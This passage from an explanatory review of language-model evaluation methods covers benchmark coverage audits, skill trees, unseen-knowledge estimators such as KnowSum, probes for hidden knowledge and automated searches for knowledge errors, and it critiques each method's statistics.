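Harmony is 1 when the groups are the same size and the model does equally well on all of them. If the model did equally well on every subject in the example above, the shares would be 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and Harmony would be 0.68. Uzunoğlu and colleagues removed near-duplicate items, taking more from the benchmarks with low Harmony. Accuracy changed significantly on those benchmarks but hardly changed on those with high Harmony.

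This is a useful warning to print beside an average score. However, Harmony compares only the groups that the benchmark contains, so a science test with no geography could still get a perfect score for evenness.

### Competency Gaps

Software that looks for topics missing from a benchmark needs a list of topics from outside that benchmark. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) takes the list from inside a language model.

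When a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token, which is a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each helps to represent many things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the whole list from a large dictionary of patterns:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_K d_K

Here x is the list of numbers for one token, each d is a pattern in the dictionary, and each a is how active that pattern is. Training penalises the network for using many patterns at once, so almost all of the a's are zero for each token. Each pattern therefore tends to correspond to one recognisable thing, which researchers call a concept. To label a concept, they give a language model the passages where the concept is most active and have it write a short description. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B has about 65,000 concepts, and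 the one for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000.

Competency Gaps runs a benchmark's questions through the model and averages each concept's activity over the tokens in each question. Call this average s for a particular concept and question. The concept's coverage in the benchmark is

coverage = (sum of s over all questions) / (the same sum for the average concept)

so a coverage of 1 is typical and 0 means that the concept never appears. The model's performance on the concept is

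performance = (sum of m × s) / (sum of s)

where m is the model's mark on each question, from 0 to 1. Suppose a concept has an activity of 0.8 in a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 in one it gets right. Its performance is (0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.2. The model's ordinary score on the two questions is 50%, but most of the concept's activity was in the question it failed. To combine several benchmarks, the method averages the results and gives every benchmark the same weight.

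Bohacek and colleagues applied this method to Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks of factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. A few concepts made up much of the coverage, and one of the most active was English Premier League football. They found 314 concepts missing from all ten benchmarks. Some were legal, such as "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Others concerned the assistant's own behaviour, such as explaining why it needs more information.

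Individual benchmarks lack far more concepts, but this is mostly harmless. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified only 4.9% of Llama's concepts as relevant to WinoGrande, a narrow test of commonsense reasoning. Bohacek and colleagues therefore used a language model to identify which missing concepts a benchmark should include.

Their most convincing results come from a second set of benchmarks, which they analysed with the small model Qwen3-4B. In SWE-bench, compilation and computer security were among the concepts with the least coverage. The benchmark takes its tasks from twelve software projects, none of which is a compiler or a security project. In MMLU, concepts for Cuba and for military conflict almost never appeared together, nor did those for historical events and the Middle East. A keyword search and a manual check confirmed that MMLU has no questions on the Cuban Missile Crisis or the Arab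 Spring. Both are standard topics in modern history courses, but their absence is hard to notice among some 16,000 questions.

Some of Llama's lowest scores were for concepts such as "The assistant needs to politely reject or redirect inappropriate requests". Concepts related to coding and to expressing a commitment to help scored highest. Bohacek and colleagues see a link between the low scores and their finding that benchmarks cover refusals poorly, and suggest that gaps in benchmarks may lead to gaps in models.

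### Problems with the method

Llama's low score on polite refusal means that it often gave wrong answers to questions whose wording activated the refusal concept. The score is weak evidence of how well Llama refuses requests, because none of the ten benchmarks grades refusals and the method measures concept activity in the question, not in the model's reply. A model that refused every inappropriate request perfectly could get the same score.

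The same feature of the method affects the list of missing concepts. Benchmark questions seldom contain an assistant explaining itself, so concepts for that behaviour would be scarce even in a benchmark that rewarded it. The medical trial with members of the public gives better evidence that asking for missing information matters, because it recorded conversations between people and models. An exam can also require students to weigh evidence without mentioning the need to do so. AGI Eval, a collection of human exam questions, may therefore test "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence" even though the method lists that concept as missing. The method is better at finding missing subjects than missing skills, because subjects show up in the wording of questions.

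A concept can also look like a weakness because it appears mostly in hard questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 20% of hard ones. If 80% of the activity for trigonometry is in hard questions, the model's score for trigonometry is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 20% = 34%. If only 20% of the activity for fractions is in hard questions, its score for fractions is 76%. The model may be no worse at trigonometry than at fractions when the questions are equally hard. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave the correction to future work.

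Rare concepts can also score zero by chance. If a model fails 40% of questions and a concept is active in only two, the model has a 16% chance of failing both by luck, which would give the concept a score of zero. Among 10,000 such concepts, about 1,600 would look like complete gaps. For three of the other models, Bohacek and colleagues sensibly listed only concepts that appeared in at least five benchmarks and 50 questions.

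Competency Gaps compares its results with those of AutoDetect, a system in which language models write questions to expose another model's faults. For Llama, AutoDetect found weaknesses in 43 of its 116 categories. Competency Gaps found weaknesses in 42 of those 43, but also in all 73 of the other categories. For Gemma 2 2B, it found them in all 116. Because the method reports weaknesses in almost every category, it would flag nearly everything on any other method's list, so the overlap with AutoDetect is not informative.

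The labels are approximate too. Llama 3.1 8B handles only text, yet one of its worst concepts was labeled as adjusting the contrast of images. The concept actually responded to image metadata, Photoshop scripts and tutorials, so anyone who acted on the label alone would have misunderstood the problem.

Bohacek and colleagues tested one weakness directly. Qwen3-4B scored badly on a concept labelled "Foreign languages, names", so they gave it a logic puzzle ten times with unnamed characters and ten times with characters called Omar and Mahmoud. It was right eight times without the names and three times with them. This is the right kind of follow-up, but a difference at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, and they used only one puzzle. The test also needed a version with English names, since adding any names might have confused such a small model.

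Other checks show that the results are stable. Dropping a random fifth of the questions barely changed the scores, and analysing Llama's results with Gemma's dictionary produced the same broad themes. The second result is reassuring, but it also suggests that the method mostly describes the text of the questions and reveals little specific to Llama.

A more basic limit is that the dictionary contains only concepts that the model represents in some form. If a model had learned nothing about electrochemistry, its dictionary would have no entry for the subject, and the analysis could not report it as missing from either the model or the benchmark. A stronger model's dictionary would help, and the experiment with Gemma's suggests that borrowing one is feasible, but it would still omit whatever the stronger model had never learned. The dictionary is therefore a poor substitute for a reference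 list that people compile from textbooks or practitioners, though it is far larger and takes almost no effort to use.

### Sorting test items into a tree of skills

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts a benchmark's items into a tree of skills without needing access to a model's internals. A language model writes a short description of the skill each item requires. Software turns the descriptions into numbers, groups similar ones, and divides each group into smaller groups until every item has its own branch. A language model then names each group, working upwards from the single items. The finished tree has a broad skill such as mathematics at the top and narrower skills below it.

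The tree shows large differences in accuracy between skills that an average score hides. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements right but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

EvalTree reports a group of items as a weakness when the model's accuracy on it is significantly below a threshold the user chooses, and the same is true of every sufficiently large group beneath it. The second condition keeps it from reporting algebra as a whole when the model is bad only at abstract algebra. Whether a low score is significant depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose the threshold is 60%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would get 24 or fewer of 60 items right only about once in a thousand tries, so a score of 24 is clearly below the threshold. But the same model would get 4 or fewer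 of 10 items right about 17% of the time, so a score of 4 could easily be luck, even though it is also 40%. EvalTree would therefore miss many weaknesses in subjects with few items.

The number of weaknesses EvalTree reports is a bad guide to how much a model lacks. When Bohacek and colleagues ran it on MATH, it listed 4 weaknesses for Gemma 2 2B, which solved 5.3% of the problems, and 71 for Llama 3.1 8B, which solved 42.7%. This is probably because Gemma failed almost every problem, so a few broad groups of problems covered all of its failures.

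EvalTree is useful because its output helps developers improve a model. When Zeng and colleagues generated training data aimed at the weaknesses it found, accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as with data aimed at mathematical reasoning in general. Targeting these weaknesses is also a more precise form of evaluation-driven development, since it fixes only weaknesses that the benchmark's items expose.

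The two methods found quite different weaknesses in the same model, a small Llama that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. EvalTree identified polynomial roots and matrices, while Competency Gaps identified multi-digit numbers, boxed final answers and C# code. A teacher would find EvalTree's list much easier to use. But Competency Gaps can sometimes identify subjects that the benchmark leaves out, which EvalTree can't do because it builds its tree entirely from the benchmark's items.

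### Results for every item

All of these analyses require data on which items a model got right, but companies usually publish only the total score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should publish the items, the model's responses and the score for each response. The same researchers have started OpenEval, a shared archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

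With item-level results, a hospital could score a model on only the questions relevant to its work, and anyone who agreed with Haupt and colleagues about which items matter could reweight the average. Item-level results would also help separate weak knowledge from hard questions. If Llama scores 34% on trigonometry questions and similar models average 34% on the same ones, the questions are probably just hard, but if the others average 60%, the weakness is specific to Llama.

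Audits can also reveal that a test measures the wrong thing. One task in bAbI, an older benchmark, is meant to test simple deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, items in the same group tended to share an answer. One group contained only items whose answer was "sheep", and in another almost every answer was "wolf". The models' success apparently depended partly on which animals they tended to name, not only on deduction.

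The most obvious objection to publishing benchmark items is that they become more likely to end up in training data. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can also use a public list to filter out known items, and that benchmark makers could hold some items back, restrict access or delay publication. Filtering works only if developers choose to do it, so holding items back seems safer for a test that still influences decisions. Leaks do little further harm to benchmarks that leading models have already mastered.

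Shared data will also be scarcest in the areas people know least about. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), another community collection of evaluation results, has about 4,600 runs for each of six popular tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, but only 943 for a Japanese financial benchmark. Comparing a model with many others therefore works best on tests that are already widely used.

Researchers often look for faulty items by calculating each item's discrimination, which is the correlation across models between success on that item and the score on the rest of the benchmark. In one analysis of MMLU, a good item had a discrimination of 0.84, while some others were near zero or negative, so models that did well overall were no more likely, or were less likely, to get them right. The likely causes are a wrong answer key or an ambiguous question.

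However, a question could also have low or negative discrimination because it tests neglected knowledge. Suppose a benchmark consisted mostly of science questions and had one about the cast of a hit comedy. Models like the first Qwen3 30B, which did badly on phil111's test of popular facts, might do well on the science and fail the comedy question. With enough such models, the comedy question's discrimination would fall to zero or below. Removing items by that statistic alone would delete the only question that exposed the gap, so a person should check the answer before removing an item.

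## Estimating what a model knows but has not shown

Auditing a benchmark requires a list of topics to compare it with, and nobody has a complete list for most fields. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest after catching only some of them. They estimate how many species they missed from how often they caught the others. Researchers have recently applied the same statistics to the facts a language model can produce.

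### Counting butterflies

In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species only once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. He then asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. As Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015) recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, the estimate comes from alternately subtracting and adding the counts: 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75. The species Corbet caught once are informative because he nearly missed them, so he probably did miss others about as rare.

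Suppose a sample of 240 draws contains 160 different items: 100 seen once, 40 seen twice and 20 seen three times. Doubling the sample should add about 100 − 40 + 20 = 80 new items.

The alternating signs follow from a short calculation. Suppose an item turns up λ times on average in a sample of this size, at random and independently of the others. The chance that it stays out of this sample but appears in a further one *t* times as large is

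e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−tλ)) = t × λe^(−λ) − t² × λ²e^(−λ)/2 + t³ × λ³e^(−λ)/6 − …

Here λe^(−λ) is the chance of seeing the item exactly once, λ²e^(−λ)/2 is the chance of seeing it exactly twice, and so on. Summed over all items, these chances give the expected number of items seen once, twice and so on. The actual counts f₁, f₂, f₃ can stand in for the expected ones, so

new items ≈ t f₁ − t² f₂ + t³ f₃ − …

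The formula doesn't require anyone to know how many items exist or how common each one is.

The counts also give an estimate of the chance that the next draw is something new. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out that this chance is about f₁/n, where *n* is the number of draws, which in the small case is 100/240, or 42%. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) describes the problem as drawing coloured balls from an urn, and cites a proof that the estimate is off by at most 2/(n + 1) on average, which is under one percentage point here. But the estimate doesn't give the number of unseen colours. If the chance of drawing a new colour is 1%, the urn may hold ten unseen colours or ten million, depending on how rare each one is.

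Looking further ahead is harder. For a further sample five times as large, the formula predicts 500 − 1,000 + 2,500 = 2,000 new items from only 1,200 draws, which is impossible. In 1976 Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted used a damped version to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew but never wrote. It multiplies the term for items seen *s* times by the chance of getting at least *s* heads in *k* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + t). The statistician chooses *k*. In the small case, the predictions are:

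| Size of the further sample | Undamped | k = 6 | k = 8 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | 80 | 76 | 78 | 79 |
| 5 times as large | 2,000 | 225 | 326 | 466 |
| 100 times as large | 19,610,000 | 386 | 757 | 1,485 |

The choice of *k* hardly affects the estimate for a sample twice as large, but it determines most of the estimate for one 100 times as large. Orlitsky and colleagues proved that damped estimates of this kind are reliable for every possible population only while *t* stays within a multiple of log n, and that no method can do fundamentally better. They also point out that methods for estimating the total number of items have to assume how rare the rarest item can be, because a population could otherwise contain another million items too rare to show up.

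Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) tested many such estimators on real and simulated data in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. The best extrapolation methods were accurate up to about ten times the observed sample size. Simple methods based on items seen once tended to underestimate the total when the population was very uneven and the sample was only 1–5% of it.

### How KnowSum works

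Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the damped formula to language models and called the method KnowSum. They repeatedly asked nine models to name 20 mathematical theorems, including rare ones. A program looked up each name on Wikipedia and then, if necessary, in two mathematical databases, and discarded names it couldn't find. It merged names that led to the same page, so "Theorem of Pythagoras" and "Pythagorean theorem" counted as one. It then counted how many theorems had appeared once, twice and so on, and used these counts to predict how many new ones would appear in a further sample 100 times as large.

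GPT-4o named 702 different theorems, and KnowSum estimated that it could name 1,189 in total. Both counts include only entries with the word "theorem" in their names. The paper's reference list has 2,558 such entries, so GPT-4o named 27% of them and could name an estimated 46%.

The estimate reveals missing knowledge only when compared with that list. It implies that GPT-4o would eventually name 487 of the 1,856 listed theorems it never named, and would never name the other 1,369. Without the list, an estimated total of 1,189 would be just as compatible with a model that lacks ten theorems as with one that lacks ten thousand. Even with the list, the estimate can't identify which 1,369 are missing. The list is also far from complete, since most theorems have neither a name nor a web page.

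Anyone with the list could test a model more directly by asking it to state each of the 1,856 theorems. This would take about a sixteenth of the 30,000 requests that Li and colleagues report for each model, and it would show which theorems the model can't state. It would also test more than names, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it. But someone would have to grade the statements, whereas a program can look up names.

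### An implausible ranking

The table gives the results for all nine models. The paper doesn't print the number of accepted names, but it can be estimated. For example, GPT-4o named the Pythagorean theorem 29,848 times, which was 5.57% of its accepted names, so the total was about 536,000.

| Model | Accepted names (approximate) | Different theorems | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 488,000 | 1,432 | 1,706 |
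| Llama 3 3B | 429,000 | 1,035 | 1,331 |
| Mistral 7B | 17,000 | 753 | 1,194 |
| GPT-4o | 536,000 | 702 | 1,189 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95,000 | 444 | 1,162 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 545,000 | 868 | 1,064 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 461,000 | 100 | 515 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 570,000 | 148 | 241 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92,000 | 120 | 201 |

According to these totals, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models of early 2025, knew less than a sixth as many theorems as a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This is not a believable ranking of what the models know. Li and colleagues point out that GPT-4o overtakes GPT-3.5 once the estimate includes unseen theorems, and that this is expected because GPT-4o had more training data. By the same standard, the implausible ranking at the bottom of the table is evidence against the method.

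One possible explanation is that the models weren't queried equally often. Li and colleagues write that they queried every model 30,000 times, and the counts for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini are consistent with that, since each named the Pythagorean theorem in nearly all of 30,000 replies. But Claude's most common theorems appear only about 5,000 times, and three of them exactly 4,994 times. Claude seems to have been queried only about 5,000 times.

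A smaller sample would lower Claude's count, but it can't be the main reason the count is low. Mistral produced 753 theorems from about 17,000 accepted names, while DeepSeek-V3 produced 148 from about 570,000. DeepSeek-V3 kept giving nearly the same list. Even its eighth most common theorem appeared in about 90% of replies.

The formula fails when a model repeats itself in this way. Suppose a model knows all 2,558 theorems but recites the same 20 every time. No theorem appears just once or twice, so the formula predicts nothing new and puts the model's total at 20. Corbet could assume that his traps would occasionally catch rare butterflies, but a model that strongly favors certain theorems may never list the others, even if it could state them well when asked.

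Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. Li and colleagues asked each model 1,000 times what job a language model might dream of having, a question with no wrong answers, and measured variety with the same formula. Llama 3 3B came up with 770 different jobs, DeepSeek-V3 with 7 and Gemini with 3. Claude fits the pattern less well. It suggested only 133 jobs, but when asked for uses of language models, it gave 696, more than any other model, so its repetitiveness may depend on the subject.

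The prompt and sampling settings also change the result, even though they don't change what a model has learned. Clearer instructions, requests for 20 names instead of 10, and a higher temperature (which makes unlikely words more likely) all raised both the observed count and the estimated total.

### How far the estimate can be trusted

Li and colleagues checked KnowSum by using a half, a third or a quarter of the replies to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain. The predictions were close. This is good evidence that KnowSum can forecast how many new answers a model will give if someone keeps asking the same thing, for up to three times as many replies as they already have.

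The published totals are extrapolated to 100 times the sample, far beyond both the tested range and the factor of about ten in Schmitz and Rahmann's review. The mathematical guarantee offers little support either, because the natural logarithm of 600,000, the number of names in 30,000 full replies, is only about 13. Li and colleagues found that their estimates level off at around 80 times the sample, but the damped formula levels off on any data, so this does not show that they had reached the limit of what the models know. With *k* = 8, the formula's weights on items seen once, twice and three times approach 8, −28 and 56 as *t* grows.

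Those weights make the total very sensitive to rare items. At 100 times the sample, each theorem seen once adds 7.7 to the estimate and each one seen twice subtracts 26.4, so a single chance repeat of a theorem seen once lowers the total by 34. Li and colleagues found that their results depended only weakly on *k*, so the estimates are more stable on real counts than in the small case above. Even so, some of their totals contradict each other. They estimate that DeepSeek-V3 knows 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical items of all kinds, which include theorems, laws, lemmas and formulas. For Gemini, the estimates are 515 theorems and 478 mathematical items. In a parallel experiment on diseases, they estimate that Mistral knows 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 human diseases in total.

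Mistakes in checking and merging names have a similar effect. Mistral's eight most common accepted names include "List of Theorems" and plain "Theorem". Those two are too frequent to affect the extrapolation, but a false name accepted only once counts as a rare theorem and adds nearly eight to the estimated total. So does an unusual spelling that the program fails to merge. Schmitz and Rahmann describe the same problem in studies of microbes, where a sequencing error can look like a new species, and researchers often delete everything seen only once. Deleting the names seen only once here would remove the evidence the method relies on.

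### Asking for the whole set

Some knowledge comes in closed sets. Astronomers recognise exactly 88 constellations, so anyone can check whether a list of them is complete. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,183 such sets for *KnowledgeBerg*, using textbooks, scientific databases, official documents and similar sources. The sets have between 5 and 161 members, with a median of 12. Eleven open models had to list every member of each set, and the researchers scored the lists with a measure that penalises both omissions and false entries:

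F1 = 2 × (correct items listed) / (items listed + items in the set)

A model that lists 60 constellations, 44 of them real, scores 88/148, or 59%. Average scores ranged from 5.3% for the smallest Qwen3.5 to 36.9% for Llama 3.3 70B. These are poor scores for sets that typically have a dozen members.

KnowledgeBerg has a big advantage over KnowSum because the tester can see which items a model omitted. But each model had only one attempt and always produced the most likely next word, so a model may know items it omitted. Some score differences seem to reflect how models answer more than what they know. For example, Gemma 3 4B scored higher than the much larger Qwen3.5 27B at listing (16.5% to 12.2%), but far lower on multiple-choice questions about the same sets (29.4% to 44.2%).

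There are 4,800 of these questions, and each requires a model to reason over a whole set, for example by sorting the constellations into groups and comparing their sizes. Across individual questions, the quality of a model's list had almost no correlation with whether it answered correctly (0.002). The researchers then gave the models various kinds of help:

| Help with the question | Average accuracy |
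|---|---|
| None | 31.9% |
| The complete set | 33.9% |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 34.1% |
| Both | 46.8% |

Supplying the set added 2 points for models that answered directly and nearly 13 for models that reasoned first. Missing or unrecalled facts were therefore lowering the models' scores, but the models made little use of the facts unless they reasoned first. The 2-point gain alone would understate how much knowledge mattered. The researchers read 100 wrong answers from the stronger Gemini 3 Flash and attributed 42 to incomplete knowledge, 38 to faulty reasoning and 17 to a failure to recognise what the question required.

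The method works only when the contents of a set are already settled. The researchers therefore left out disputed and fast-changing topics, and they acknowledge that few of their sets are large.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain traces of a fact that the model has stored but doesn't state. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such traces in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They drew 1,000 answers to each question from each model and added the correct answer by hand if it hadn't appeared, which happened for 64% of questions.

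They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as it processes a question and a proposed answer, and estimates whether the answer is right. The training used about 2,000 other questions. Unlike the sparse autoencoders in Competency Gaps, which find patterns without an answer key, a probe needs examples with known answers. The measure of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

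One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the probability that Gemma would write them put the correct answer first in 3 of the 8 pairs. Asking Gemma whether each answer was true got 5 pairs right, and the probe got all 8.

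Across the three models and four kinds of question, the probe always scored higher than the best measure based on the model's outputs, by 40% on average. The advantage was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. In about 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A method that relies on repeated sampling, as KnowSum does, would count such a fact as unknown.

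Some of the 40% gap may come from the comparison itself, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same four kinds of question and the output-based measures were not. A model that can rank an answer first may also have only weak evidence for it. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a probability of just 47%, which was enough to rank it first because the alternatives scored so low.

This hidden knowledge is also hard to turn into better answers. The models' ordinary accuracy averaged 21.2%. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 samples raised it to 23.7%. Adding the correct answer to the candidates by hand raised it to 32.0%, but that requires already knowing the answer.

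If a probe can pick out the right answer, the model probably holds some information about it. But a probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because a better probe might succeed. Probes also require access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most leading models.

### Failed recall and missing knowledge

How much a model seems to know depends on how strong a hint it gets. KnowSum's request for any 20 theorems gives almost no hint, while a direct question narrows the search to one fact. Calderon and colleagues test for stored facts by giving the strongest hint, the passage leading up to the fact, and their method works on both closed and open models. They suggest that, in the right context, a model may produce facts that seem to exist only in its internal activity.

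Their test lets a model answer eight times without reasoning first, and counts the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers are correct. Gemma 3 1B failed on 85% of the facts despite getting the same passages, so most answers aren't obvious from the text, though a larger model could make better guesses from the same clues. Gemma 3 27B failed on 23%. As the models in this family grew, more of their errors came from failed recall and fewer from missing facts.

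The distinction matters most for obscure subjects. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular pages | Obscure pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |

Multiplying down the columns gives the model's scores on an ordinary quiz, about 84% for the popular facts and 60% for the obscure ones. A developer might respond by buying more text on obscure subjects, even though most of the gap between the two scores comes from recall.

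Models have similar trouble with questions that reverse the order of the original text. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when asked in the original order and 74.0% in reverse. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder for the models than direct ones, so they could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

Reasoning before answering helps models recall facts that they have stored but can't recall directly. In models designed to reason, it recovered 40–65% of such facts, against 5–20% of facts that they hadn't stored. Even so, the strongest models couldn't recall 11–12% of the facts. A wrong answer after reasoning is therefore stronger, though not conclusive, evidence of missing knowledge than a quick wrong answer.

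A tester could use these results to sort the 1,856 theorems that GPT-4o never named by asking for each theorem directly, then letting the model reason, and then supplying a passage that leads up to the statement. If the model states a theorem only at the last step, it has stored the theorem but can't readily recall it. If it never states the theorem, the theorem is probably missing. Calderon and colleagues spent about $500 to test a leading model on 2,150 facts, so at the same rate testing the theorems would cost about $430, plus the work of preparing the questions.

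Searches over Wikipedia can provide material for such tests on a much larger scale, but only for facts that somebody has written down. Li and colleagues say their method can't yet count proof techniques, because a program can't easily tell which techniques a proof uses or whether two proofs use the same one. None of these methods would easily reveal that a model lacked a useful technique.

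## Automated searches for knowledge errors

Wikipedia contains too many facts to ask a model about all of them. Several groups of researchers have therefore written programs that use a model's earlier answers to choose the next questions, so that most questions cover subjects where the model is likely to fail. These searches find specific errors that a developer can inspect and perhaps repair, but they are much less useful for estimating how much a model doesn't know.

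### Choosing what to ask

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, treat writing a test as an optimisation problem. They want a topic that matters to people, that even the best model finds hard, and on which models rank in an unexpected order. For each candidate topic, they calculate

J = novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

AutoBencher measures difficulty as the error rate of the best model, and separability as the average distance of the models' scores from their mean. To measure novelty, it predicts each model's score on a topic from its scores on existing benchmarks, then subtracts the rank correlation between the predicted and actual scores from 1. A topic on which models rank as usual has a novelty near 0, so AutoBencher searches for exceptions to the strong correlations between benchmarks.

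In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics within a subject such as history. The program drops any topic whose Wikipedia article has fewer than 500,000 views. GPT-4 then reads the relevant articles and writes 50 questions and answers on each remaining topic. The model under test answers the questions without the articles. GPT-4 sees the scores before it proposes the next five topics. After eight rounds, the program calculates J for every topic and writes a larger test on the best one. A run costs about $15.

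The best model had an error rate of 44% on the resulting history questions, compared with 10% on those in MMLU. AutoBencher also found gaps that an average would hide. Gemini Pro ranked sixth on existing economics tests but sixteenth on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford. OpenChat-3.5 rose from eighth to second on the same questions. The page-view rule would probably also admit popular entertainment, such as a hit television comedy, but the researchers looked for knowledge gaps mainly in academic subjects.

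In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) let a model, which they call the scientist, choose the tasks. The scientist sees some of the earlier tasks and writes a new kind of task as a short program, with instructions and a scoring rule. It discards ideas too similar to old ones. A second model, the subject, tries each task several times. With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 attempts to write a task produced 1,330 new kinds. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search was far from running out of new tasks.

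These tasks range much more widely than Wikipedia questions and include ciphers, legal texts and invented languages. But the search covers only what the scientist model proposes. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the scientist, it generated 2,873 new kinds of task, many of them unlike any of GPT-4o's. Lu and colleagues sensibly suggest using several scientist models, although a subject that none of them proposes would still go untested.

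### Following errors through Wikipedia

Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, start from an encyclopedia instead of a model's ideas. Their method, Stochastic Error Ascent, searches 28.8 million paragraphs from 7.1 million Wikipedia pages. It relies on the assumption that errors cluster, so that paragraphs similar to one the model failed are good places to look for more. The steps are:

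1. Draw 40 paragraphs at random from Wikipedia's 13 main categories. GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions about each one, including rephrased versions, for a total of 25 per paragraph.
2. Put the questions to the model under test, which doesn't see the paragraphs. Any paragraph on which it gets more than half of the questions wrong becomes a lead.
3. Find the pages whose summaries are most similar to the leads, then the most similar paragraphs on those pages. Pick 40 of these at random as the next batch.
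4. For each lead, average the error rates of all the paragraphs that the search has reached through it. Drop the lead if the average is below 50%.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Suppose a model fails a paragraph about a football season in the 1950s, and the search then finds three similar paragraphs. The search keeps the lead if the model's error rates on them are 80%, 70% and 60%, an average of 70%, but drops it if they are 40%, 30% and 20%, an average of 30%.

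Twenty rounds produce 20,000 questions and cost about $41 when GPT-4o is being tested. The questions cover only 800 paragraphs, or one in 36,000, so the choice of paragraphs matters a lot. When Song and colleagues replaced the guided choice with a random one, the error rate hardly rose as the search went on.

Stochastic Error Ascent was also compared with AutoBencher, using 2,000 questions from each method. The average error rate across the models was 0.38 with Stochastic Error Ascent and 0.30 with AutoBencher. These rates are comparable, but AutoBencher also has to find popular topics that produce surprising model rankings, so a method that searches only for errors should be expected to find more of them.

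Song and colleagues' other main result is that their method, Stochastic Error Ascent, finds 40.7 times more errors than Automated Capability Discovery, but the two totals aren't comparable. Stochastic Error Ascent counts paragraphs on which the model got most questions wrong, while Automated Capability Discovery counts kinds of task that the model failed, such as a type of logic puzzle. Stochastic Error Ascent also deliberately looks for more paragraphs like the ones it has found, so ten paragraphs about one football league can count as ten errors. Automated Capability Discovery discards near-duplicates and looks for successes as well as failures.

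The reported costs are also puzzling. Song and colleagues say they gave both methods the same budget, but that each error cost 599 times less to find with their own. If the budgets were equal, finding 40.7 times as many errors would make each one only 40.7 times cheaper.

### Grouping errors into patterns

A developer with a list of several hundred wrong answers still has to work out what they have in common. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, combines a search for failures with a way of grouping them.

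The search starts from benchmark questions that the model failed. At each step, it either looks for a new topic or writes a variation on an earlier question. To find a new topic, the question-writing model reads examples of what the search has covered and proposes something different. To write a variation, it changes details such as names. The program decides which of the two to do, and which earlier question to build on, by choosing the option with the highest value of

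failure rate so far + β√(log N / n)

Here *n* is the number of times the search has tried an option, N is the total number of tries across the competing options, and β controls how strongly the search favours options it has rarely tried. Suppose β is 0.5. An option with 12 failures in 20 tries has a failure rate of 0.60 and a bonus of 0.20, so it scores 0.80. Another with one failure in two tries scores 0.50 + 0.62 = 1.12, so the search tries it next even though its failure rate is lower. If the second option reaches 10 failures in 20 tries, both get the same bonus and the search goes back to the first.

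A language model describes what went wrong in each failure, and software groups failures with similar questions and similar mistakes. The language model then describes each group. It is given a few typical failures, along with some borderline ones, each paired with a similar question that the model under test got right. These pairs should stop the description from being too broad. For example, if a model gets the dates of medieval battles wrong but those of modern battles right, the description shouldn't say that it is bad at dates. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (Wang and Lu, 2026) has a related aim. It trains a program to find both questions that a model can confidently answer and questions that it can't.

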